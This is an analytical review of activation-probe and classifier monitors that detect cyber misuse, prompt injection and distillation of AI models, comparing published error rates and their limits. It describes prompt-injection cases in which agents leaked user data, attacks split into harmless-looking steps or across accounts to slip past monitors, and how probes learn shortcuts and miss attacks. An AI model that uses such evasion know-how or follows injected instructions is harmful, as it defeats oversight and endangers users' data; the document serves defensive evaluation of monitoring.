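The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. The activations in the last few tokens can reflect everything said earlier in the conversation, so the window rule doesn't make this gap inevitable. But the probe had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from and may not have learned to use that information.

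A linear probe with the moving average from Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 bioweapons tests missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. It was probably detecting the subject of the conversation more than its purpose.

### How a low total can include many misses

The last row of the table is not the share of prompts that a detector gets wrong. It is the study's weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts far more heavily than missed attacks. The published totals correspond to this calculation:

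weighted error = (50 × average ordinary false-alarm rate + 5 × average miss rate + 2 × average hard-negative false-alarm rate) ÷ 57

The selected probe's three averages are 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%. The next table shows how many percentage points each contributes to the total.

| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Missed attacks | 1.45 | 1.01 |
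| False alarms on hard negatives | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Total | 2.62 | 2.04 |

The probe's total differs slightly from the published 2.64% because the published rates are rounded. Read literally, the paper's formula weights each of the nine test sets rather than the three averages. That would give 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the probe would still come second.

The probe missed 42.46% of the adaptive red-teaming attacks, but these misses account for only about 0.74 percentage points of its 2.64% weighted error. Missing all of them would have raised the error to about 3.65%, still well below the 6.18% of the linear probe that averaged over all tokens.

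A monitor that never flagged anything would have a weighted error of 8.8%. The moving-average probe scored 8.63%, barely better by this measure than having no monitor. Two versions of MultiMax did much worse than no monitor, scoring 21.93% and 38.14%, because they flagged so many long ordinary prompts. A higher threshold might have reduced the error for some of these designs, but the need for one wasn't apparent from results on the short prompts used to set it.

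### Does a probe beat the language models?

The rolling-window probe with MultiMax scoring has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only language model it beats is the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71% and missed more than half of the long attacks. These figures come from the paper's results table and contradict the claim in its text that the probe outperforms all the language models in the study.

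The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, which weighted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily as the later version. Under that weighting, two other rolling-window probes did beat all the language models, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe named in the text had an error of 0.95%, slightly higher than Pro's. Whether a probe or a language model has the lowest error therefore depends on how heavily the developer weights missed attacks.

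The error bars are too wide to settle the order, and Kramár and colleagues caution that most of the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also measure different things. Those for probes show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies from new random starting points, while those for language models show the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts. The limited number of prompts also makes the probe results uncertain, but the probe intervals don't include that uncertainty.

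The published rates on the 812 long ordinary prompts correspond to ten false alarms for the selected probe and six for Flash. Because false alarms on ordinary prompts count so heavily, the probe's four extra ones account for over a third of the gap between the two totals.

The comparison also favours the probe because the researchers trained it on labelled examples and set its threshold to minimise the weighted error, whereas Flash had only an instruction and gave a yes-or-no answer. They tried eight other instructions for Flash, but none reduced both false alarms and misses. A version of Flash fine-tuned for the task, like the external classifiers in Anthropic's weapons tests, might have done considerably better. The results fit Kramár and colleagues' more cautious summary that their best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro.

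### Hard negatives in cybersecurity

The selected probe wrongly flagged about half as many short security questions as Flash did. This is its most encouraging result for security professionals, but the test sets were small. The published percentages match 10 false alarms for the probe and 21 for Flash out of 149 short questions, and 7 and 12 out of 61 conversations. The difference on conversations could easily be due to chance.

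The questions may also have been easier than many that professionals ask. The researchers describe them as questions about past incidents, requests to review code for flaws, and questions from learners on educational platforms. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks based on vulnerable software, divides security work into three stages: explaining a flaw, demonstrating it with a proof of concept, and exploiting it. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the explanation describes how poor error handling lets the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, and an exploit uses a flaw to run the attacker's code or gain access.

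Most of Kramár and colleagues' harmless questions seem to belong to the first stage. Penetration testers often need the third, so a false-alarm rate of 6.71% on questions about past breaches is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag their work.

Even experts may disagree about how to classify a request. According to *CyberDualEval*, public software repositories use "PoC" (proof of concept) and "exploit" inconsistently, so copying their labels can put a crash demonstration in the same class as a working attack. A probe trained on such labels would learn the inconsistency. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their detectors' poor results, though they still consider all the detectors far from solving the problem.

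Research on other harmful requests suggests that more careful labels would not be enough. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 450 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one about the same material. The probes had learned from broad collections in which harmful and harmless requests usually concern different subjects. On the matched pairs, the same probes and thresholds either blocked legitimate work or missed harmful requests. The study doesn't focus on cyberattacks, but attackers and defenders also make requests about the same material.

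Misuse is also harder to detect in coding tools, because users can ask for a component without saying what it is for. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that this often hides malicious purposes. For example, someone writing either backup software or ransomware could ask for code that encrypts every file in a folder and deletes the originals. If nothing in the conversation indicates which one they are writing, the activations can't reliably show it either.

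### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so Kramár and colleagues also combined them in a cascade. Flash classified only the prompts with intermediate probe scores.

An invented example shows how combining the two detectors can produce fewer errors than using either alone. Suppose the probe gives confident scores to 920 of 1,000 prompts and gets 10 of those wrong. It gets 30 of the other 80 wrong, for a total of 40 errors. Flash makes 25 errors on the first group and 10 on the second, for a total of 35. Using the probe for the first group and Flash for the second leaves 20 errors.

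To find the two thresholds, the researchers start with Flash classifying every prompt. They sort the prompts by probe score and gradually reassign them to the probe from either end, treating the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each step, they choose the end where the change adds the least error per Flash call avoided. The total error falls at first because the probe correctly classifies some of these prompts that Flash gets wrong. It starts to rise once the probe is used on prompts that Flash classifies more accurately.

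At the best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars again overlap. Flash was a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The size of the saving is uncertain. The paper states that Flash judges 8% of prompts at the best setting, but an appendix puts the figure at about 3%, and the introduction gives the cost as roughly one-fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. If the escalated prompts were of average length, judging 8% of prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as judging them all, and judging 3% about one-thirty-third. The cost could be one-fiftieth if the probe classifies most of the longest prompts without Flash, since a million-token prompt costs far more to judge than a short question. The paper doesn't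 confirm this explanation.

The 8% figure also depends on the mix of test prompts, which contains far more attacks and near-attacks than ordinary traffic does. On live traffic, the probe would probably give confident scores more often. The researchers also plotted results for each setting on the test data itself, so the best setting may look slightly better than it would on new prompts. They considered this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter.

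A developer with a fixed budget could switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to meet that budget exactly. Kramár and colleagues show that the setting with the lowest error never requires this. They also warn against it because an attacker could resubmit the same prompt until it was checked against the more lenient pair.

### Searching for better probes

Choosing a good design mattered much more than training each design from 100 random starting points. Keeping the copy that did best on the validation data lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median improvement was only 0.3 points. Switching from the linear averaging probe to the best design lowered the error of a typical copy from 6.4% to 2.5%. For the moving-average probe, the copy that did best in validation did slightly worse than the median copy on the test. The validation set was a weak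 guide to which copy to keep because it contained few of the kinds of prompt that caused problems later.

The researchers also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The search independently produced the idea behind MultiMax, and the final design uses both the highest and the lowest value that each set of weights produces anywhere in the prompt.

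The final AlphaEvolve probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard attention probe and 2.64% for the hand-designed probe. The gap between AlphaEvolve's probe and the hand-designed one is too small to show which is better. When the researchers simulated repeating the training and selection process, the hand-designed probe did better 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve's feedback also included some long prompts, which the researchers did not use to select the other probes. Its probe's good performance on long attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a design can handle long attacks that weren't used to develop it.

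The search also selected some designs that scored well because of a lucky starting point, which accounted for part of the apparent early progress. Running several copies of each design reduced this problem.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instruction that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed when it disguised attacks. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. In early runs, the search found prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring treated a missing response as a successful attack. The researchers had to count missing responses as failures.

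### Agents and attacks split into steps

All of these tests cover only what a user sends, but an AI agent can carry out much of an attack through its own actions. An attacker might ask an agent to list the machines on a network, then find out which software versions they run, and later write a script that logs in to one of them. Each of these could also be a legitimate request from a system administrator.

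*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this kind of attack as a series of messages that each seem almost certainly harmless but together provide everything the attacker needs. In one version, the attacker puts an unrelated harmless request between consecutive steps. The agent may do something recognisably harmful, such as collecting passwords, well before it completes the attack, which would give a monitor an earlier chance to intervene.

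An activation monitor might have an advantage when all the steps occur in one conversation, since the activations at the last step could reflect the steps' combined purpose. An input monitor would also cover the agent's own earlier actions if the system feeds them back to the model in its next input. But Kramár and colleagues' probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, even though those conversations eventually became openly malicious. An attack that never becomes openly malicious would probably be harder to detect.

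If the attacker spreads the steps across several accounts, no single set of activations reflects the whole attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that a standard monitor almost always caught cyberattacks split into a sequence of steps, but caught only about 20% of those distributed among separate agents and accounts. The experiment didn't test an activation monitor, but a probe that scores each conversation separately would have the same limitation.

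No later public study seems to measure how accurately activation monitors detect cyber misuse by agents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) surveys monitors for long agent runs, but those it describes read the agent's tool calls and their results. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reviews probes on agents, but these detect prompt injection, hijacking or collusion. It also cites a warning that such probes may respond to an agent's situation rather than to what the agent does. A probe for cyber misuse with this flaw could flag every agent that works on a security task.

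Other researchers have used Google's designs or similar ones for different purposes. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a comparison method on four tasks, including detecting repetitive reasoning and classifying unsafe prompts in several languages, but none is specifically about cyberattacks. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tests whether a probe can recognise vulnerable code. On unfamiliar types of flaw, the probe scored the vulnerable version of a function above the repaired one 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could help programmers find mistakes, but detecting vulnerable code is not the same as detecting misuse, because careless programmers write it too.

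After analysing how attackers had misused its models, Anthropic expanded its probes to cover high-risk behaviour found in those cases. This should make the probes more relevant to real attacks, but Anthropic gave no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the new detections when it announced them.

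## Offline tests on prompt injection

In a prompt-injection attack, the user is usually the victim, and the hostile text arrives in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several demonstrated cases. In one, an attacker got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data by sending an email, without the user having to click on a link or open a file. In another, a message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

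A monitor can't rely on the topic of an instruction to detect prompt injection, because "Send the report to this address" is an ordinary request if the user typed it but an attack if a stranger put it in a document. Probes have achieved near-perfect scores at detecting injected instructions, but their scores drop considerably when researchers remove clues unrelated to the attack.

### Comparing activations before and after reading

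In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues published an early method for detecting what they call task drift, where the model departs from the user's request because of something it has read in a document. Their probe classifies the difference between the last token's activations with and without the document.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. A summarising task gives (0.5, 1.2) alone and (1.4, 0.3) with a poisoned document. A translation task gives (2.0, −0.4) alone and (2.9, −1.3) with a poisoned document. The difference is (0.9, −0.9) both times, although the original vectors have little in common. The probe can therefore work on tasks that were not in its training data.

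The researchers also wrapped each input in a template with instructions for the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. A deployed model wouldn't normally process that template, so using it would require extra computation. They later found that the probe might work without it.

Researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by inserting instructions into paragraphs from question-answering collections. The training instructions were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test instructions included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. On Phi-3 14B, the probe reached 0.996, compared with 0.974 for Prompt Guard, Meta's text classifier, and 0.988 for Prompt Shields, a proprietary classifier.

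The same probe's score fell to 0.934 on a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, code and subtler instructions. Prompt Guard's score fell to 0.728. The proprietary classifier, whose training data resembled this set, scored 0.959. Retraining raised the probe's score to 0.989. So even in 2024, the near-perfect figure depended on how closely the test resembled the training data.

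The idea of comparing the model with itself has held up better than the scores, which are all AUROCs and so don't show the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The method also assumes that a user's task comes first and a document follows, but an agent may read dozens of tool results in one run.

### Detectors that read attention patterns

Other detectors use the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Each attention step has several heads, each with its own weights. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that at the last token, certain heads normally give a lot of weight to the user's instruction, but during an attack the weight moves to the injected instruction. Its detector averages the weight that these heads give to the user's instruction and flags the input when the average falls below a threshold.

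Hung and colleagues reported that attention heads chosen once on synthetic data also worked on other datasets. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests that claim on agents and replaces the single threshold with a trained linear classifier.

Researchers also differ over whether to detect every injection or only those the model follows. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs with the main attack format. A monitor that flags every injection would therefore interrupt many runs in which the model would not have carried out the attacker's task. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate probes on attention heads to detect whether an injection is present and whether the model follows it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports scores separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks, and doesn't count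 an attack as successful if the response only quotes or translates the injected text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a version of their "task drift" detector gave similar scores whether or not the model had carried out the injected task. Despite its name, it seems to detect that the model has recognised an instruction, which happens before the model follows or ignores it.

### How a probe can pass the test without detecting the injection

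In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on an agent's activations just before it replies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath repeated the method on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, collecting about 23,000 runs per model in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

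Dong and colleagues label a moment in an agent's run as an attack if the agent has just read injected text, and they take the harmless examples from other moments in attacked runs. The attack examples therefore tend to come at different points in the conversation than the harmless ones, and after longer tool results. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool result, without any text or activations. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on, close to the probes' scores.

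Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already raised this concern about an agent that works from screenshots, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They studied one model on one benchmark and called any wider conclusion a conjecture. Kale and Vishwanath's results give that wider conclusion much more support for agents that read text.

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting, or with an instruction meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained a new probe on examples that included clean runs and harmless formatted notices. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5. In each cell, the first figure is for applications used in training and the second is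 for new ones.

| What the agent has just read | Original probe flags | Retrained probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| The tool result without the injection | 80%, 70% | 17%, 6% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98%, 94% | 11%, 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a person | 90%, 82% | 33%, 15% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | 98%, 95% | 96%, 58% |

The original probe had learned something about injections, since it tended to score an attack above its clean counterpart, with a median AUROC of 0.87. But its scores depended mostly on the stage of the conversation and on whether the text looked like an instruction. The new training data reduced both problems but made the probe miss many plain-text attacks in new applications.

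Adding clean runs or formatted notices to the training data mainly reduced false alarms on the type of example added. In familiar applications, adding only the clean counterparts cut false alarms on them from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of the formatted notices. With only the notices added, it flagged 12% of the notices and 37% of the clean counterparts. The improvement also transferred poorly to other attack formats. In familiar applications, the retrained probe flagged 49% of harmless notices placed behind a "TODO:" or a fake system message.

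A stricter threshold narrows the gap between the two probes. With thresholds that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of successful attacks in those applications and the original caught 79%. Most of that gain came from a new fitting procedure, which reached 91% on the old data. In new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the original 80%. When the researchers set the threshold on each new application's own traffic, the original probe caught 87% and the retrained probe 74%. A developer who can tune the threshold on their own application's traffic may therefore gain less from the new training data than the table suggests.

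Even with the retrained probe, the default threshold would produce many hours of checking. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool results contain attacks, a high rate for web pages, and that a second detector takes one second to check each flagged result. For every million tool results, the original probe would require about 88 hours of checking and the retrained one 21 hours. The retrained probe would flag 74,000 results, of which at most 10,000 could be attacks.

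### Does reading activations beat reading the text?

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier, which weighs the words in the latest tool result, on the same improved data. It separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe. In new applications, with a threshold set on local traffic, the classifier stopped 87% of successful attacks, compared with 74% for the probe. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the classifier stopped 38% and the probe stopped 82%. The probe was also better at catching plain-text attacks.

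These results suggest that activations help most when a developer has no normal traffic to set a threshold with. They don't show that probes beat the best text detectors, because the comparison didn't include a language model trained for the task. The detection rates in familiar applications may also be overstated for both methods. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's bank account or email address throughout an application, so a detector could learn to recognise those details.

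### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether probes work on data from sources they were not trained on. He used 18 public datasets, with 105,000 samples of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, and merged two of the datasets into one for this test. He then trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

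| Model | AUROC when training includes every dataset | AUROC on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their samples correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. For instance, if every email in the training data comes from a harmless dataset, the probe can learn to classify emails as safe. Fomin trained a classifier to identify each sample's source dataset from Llama's activations, and it was right 89% of the time.

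Accuracy also fell on datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. Results on the same dataset could also differ greatly between models. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the samples and removing the directions in activation space that best predicted a sample's source, but none came close to restoring the lost accuracy.

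He also compared the Llama probe with text-based detectors. The probe's figures below come from held-out datasets.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 raised far fewer false alarms than the probe, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. Fomin reports that the probe still caught more indirect injections when he matched their false-positive rates. But Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard were used as released, while the probe was trained on sixteen other datasets from the same collection, so some of its lead may come from that training rather than from access to activations.

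The instructed model's performance depended heavily on its prompt. On a smaller test, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections across four versions of the prompt. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With the best usable version, it caught 46.0% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at the same rate. A 3.5% false-positive rate would be tolerable only in a cascade.

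### Attack success in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to obey, which is closer to what users care about. In its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says that many of its products run "prompt injection probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Kale and Vishwanath take these to be activation probes. That fits how Anthropic uses "probe" elsewhere, although the card's discussion of prompt injection doesn't specify what the probes read.

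The card compares attack success with and without added safeguards. The automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operates a graphical interface. For browser use, Anthropic ran its own test with attacks from professional red-teamers, allowing 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. The figures below are for models that reason before answering.

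| Test and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | Probes |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | Probes |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | Probes |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | Probes |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | Probes and a tool-call classifier |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | Probes and a tool-call classifier |

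The coding results are the best evidence that the probes work. With Opus 4.8, the probes cut the attack success rate by 70%, and by 76% when the model didn't reason first. In computer use, the reductions for Opus 4.8 were only 28% and 40%, respectively. Opus 5 had too few successful attacks in computer use to interpret, about 15 without probes and 7 with them, all in a single scenario. The probes made little difference for Mythos 5 in coding, where the success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%.

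The browser results, which look the most impressive, reflect the combined effect of the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, because both are part of "auto mode". Changes to the model also matter a great deal. Without any safeguards, the success rate of prompt injection attacks in coding fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5, a larger drop than the probes achieved on Opus 4.8.

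Older figures are harder to attribute to any one safeguard. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The chart doesn't separate the effect of probes from that of other measures. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reported that an attacker with 200 attempts in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures count an attacker as successful if any attempt works, so they are much higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

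Safeguards against other misuse can also trigger during an injection test. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without injection-specific safeguards but with Anthropic's usual blocking classifiers. According to Anthropic, about half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The fallback made almost no difference to security, with one successful attack in 1,653 fallback runs and four in the 5,471 runs that stayed on Fable 5.1. The user is the victim in these scenarios, but the fallback left that user with the weaker model even when the attack failed.

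### False alarms on harmless instructions

Anthropic's tables of attack success don't include how often the probes flag harmless tool results. That rate matters because ordinary documents often contain instructions. A README file, which explains how to use a piece of software, may include instructions to run an installation command. Running the command is correct if the user asked an agent to install the software, but a security failure if the user asked only for a summary. The document is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the document can't tell them apart.

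Abdelnabi and colleagues object to a model obeying any instruction in outside text. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection more narrowly, as text that asks the agent to do something the user didn't request. An email saying "please reply by Friday" doesn't count, because the request is addressed to a person. The retrained probe, which had not been trained on this kind of text, still flagged 33% of such instructions in familiar applications at the default threshold.

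Abdelnabi and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared questions put directly to the model with the same questions asked rhetorically and then answered in the text. A probe on layer 23 of Phi-3 separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997, while a probe on layer 7 did little better than guessing. However, an answered rhetorical question is easier to recognise as harmless than an email asking somebody to do something.

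Real email also causes false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 17.4% of messages from Enron, a collection of company emails, when he left it out of training. The probe flagged only 0.4% of a set of general questions and requests. Text classifiers have the same problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests them on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reports severe false alarms on clean documents in one collection. Training on a smaller share of poisoned documents reduced these false alarms but weakened detection even more.

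*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by training an attention-based classifier on three classes instead of two: text without instructions, instructions consistent with the higher-priority instruction, and instructions that conflict with it. In the README example, the installation command would belong to the second class if the user had asked for the software. This seems a better match for what agents do, because the label depends on the user's request as well as the document.

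The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If it removes the flagged tool result, an agent asked to answer a customer's email may never see the customer's question. If it halts the run, the agent may leave a job half done. The risk of a false alarm during a run grows with the number of tool results the agent reads.

When the suspected misuse is a prompt injection, the developer can have the agent ask the user whether to follow the README. This would make no sense for weapons requests, where the user is the suspect, but here the user isn't and usually knows the answer. A false alarm then causes a short interruption instead of wrongly stopping the agent, provided the questions are rare enough that people still read them before clicking "yes".

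## What is known about detecting distillation

Most of the public evidence on detecting distillation attacks comes from developers' reports of campaigns they found. These reports can show which clues revealed a campaign, but they can't establish a miss rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. They also don't count the innocent accounts that the same clues flagged.

### The 2026 disclosures

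In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of 16 million distillation exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts were repetitive and targeted a few valuable abilities, chiefly coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

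Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to identify the companies. For MiniMax, it also matched the campaign's timing to the company's public product plans. Activations contain none of this information, so even if the attributions are all correct, they aren't evidence that a probe could have found these campaigns.

The three companies had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. China has publicly rejected the distillation claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse the same three companies of distillation, along with Alibaba,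 StepFun and Z.AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a second round of cases, involving seven Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

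An earlier count for Alibaba was much lower. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day in the later count. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have missed much of it at first.

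Other American developers report similar activity. In a February letter to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to try to copy its models' abilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

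Finding a campaign doesn't show how much it helped the company behind it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's share of the February exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains across the three companies were substantial, but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

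### Requests for hidden reasoning

A detector can recognise an attempt to extract a model's full reasoning, which is one kind of distillation attempt, from a single exchange. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers keep the full text from users, often showing a summary instead. A competitor wants the full text because it shows how to reach an answer. In an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

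Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block requests to repeat hidden reasoning or to write all of it to an external output, but Anthropic still lets users ask for a lesson on a concept or a walkthrough of a code review. The detector therefore has to distinguish "explain why you chose this algorithm" from "copy out everything you thought before choosing it". A developer could train a probe on labelled pairs like this one, because the whole request is available in the activations at the end of the prompt.

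Anthropic may already use an activation probe to detect distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that in October the company described its extraction detector as a "two-stage classifier". This could mean a probe followed by an external classifier, or two external classifiers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% and considers the system about as robust as its bioweapons safeguards.

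A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be more tolerable for distillation than for weapons requests, because distillation can make up a much larger share of traffic. If 0.3% of exchanges were extraction attempts and the detector caught 90% of them, about 73% of its flags would be correct. With the same detection and false-positive rates, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct if only ten exchanges in a million were harmful.

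Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic also restricted how hidden reasoning can move between accounts and banned tens of thousands of accounts, and either change could account for much of the fall. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of attempts the classifier catches. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers switched to a method it hadn't noticed, that would look like a fall in extraction too.

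OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test with automated attackers. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in response to the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. These figures reflect the combined effect of model training, classifiers and API restrictions. They don't measure false alarms, and a developer could reduce attack success to zero by allowing any number of them.

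The public evidence doesn't establish how accurately an activation monitor detects distillation. In the closest case, Anthropic says that Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded its distillation attacks. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's cyber safeguards include a probe, but they respond to cyberattack requests whether or not the answers are meant for distillation.

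Another laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Even if a detector missed only one technique in a thousand, a laboratory that tried this many would find about twelve that worked. However, thousands of failed attempts from related accounts are a clear warning if the developer looks at them together.

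### Pooling flags within an account

Much of the harvesting uses requests that any customer might make, such as fixing a bug, and doesn't involve hidden reasoning. A weak detector can still help if the developer counts its flags over many exchanges.

If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would have about 667. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary exchanges and 3% of harvesting ones. A single flag would be very weak evidence of harvesting, but over 667 exchanges an ordinary account would average 6.7 flags and a harvesting account 20. If flags are independent, the standard deviations would be about 2.6 and 4.4 flags, so the two groups would overlap only a little.

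| Exchanges per account | Flags needed to act | Ordinary accounts caught | Harvesting accounts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 56 | 3 | 1.9% | 24% |
| 667 | 13 | 1.9% | 96% |
| 667 | 17 | 0.05% | 78% |

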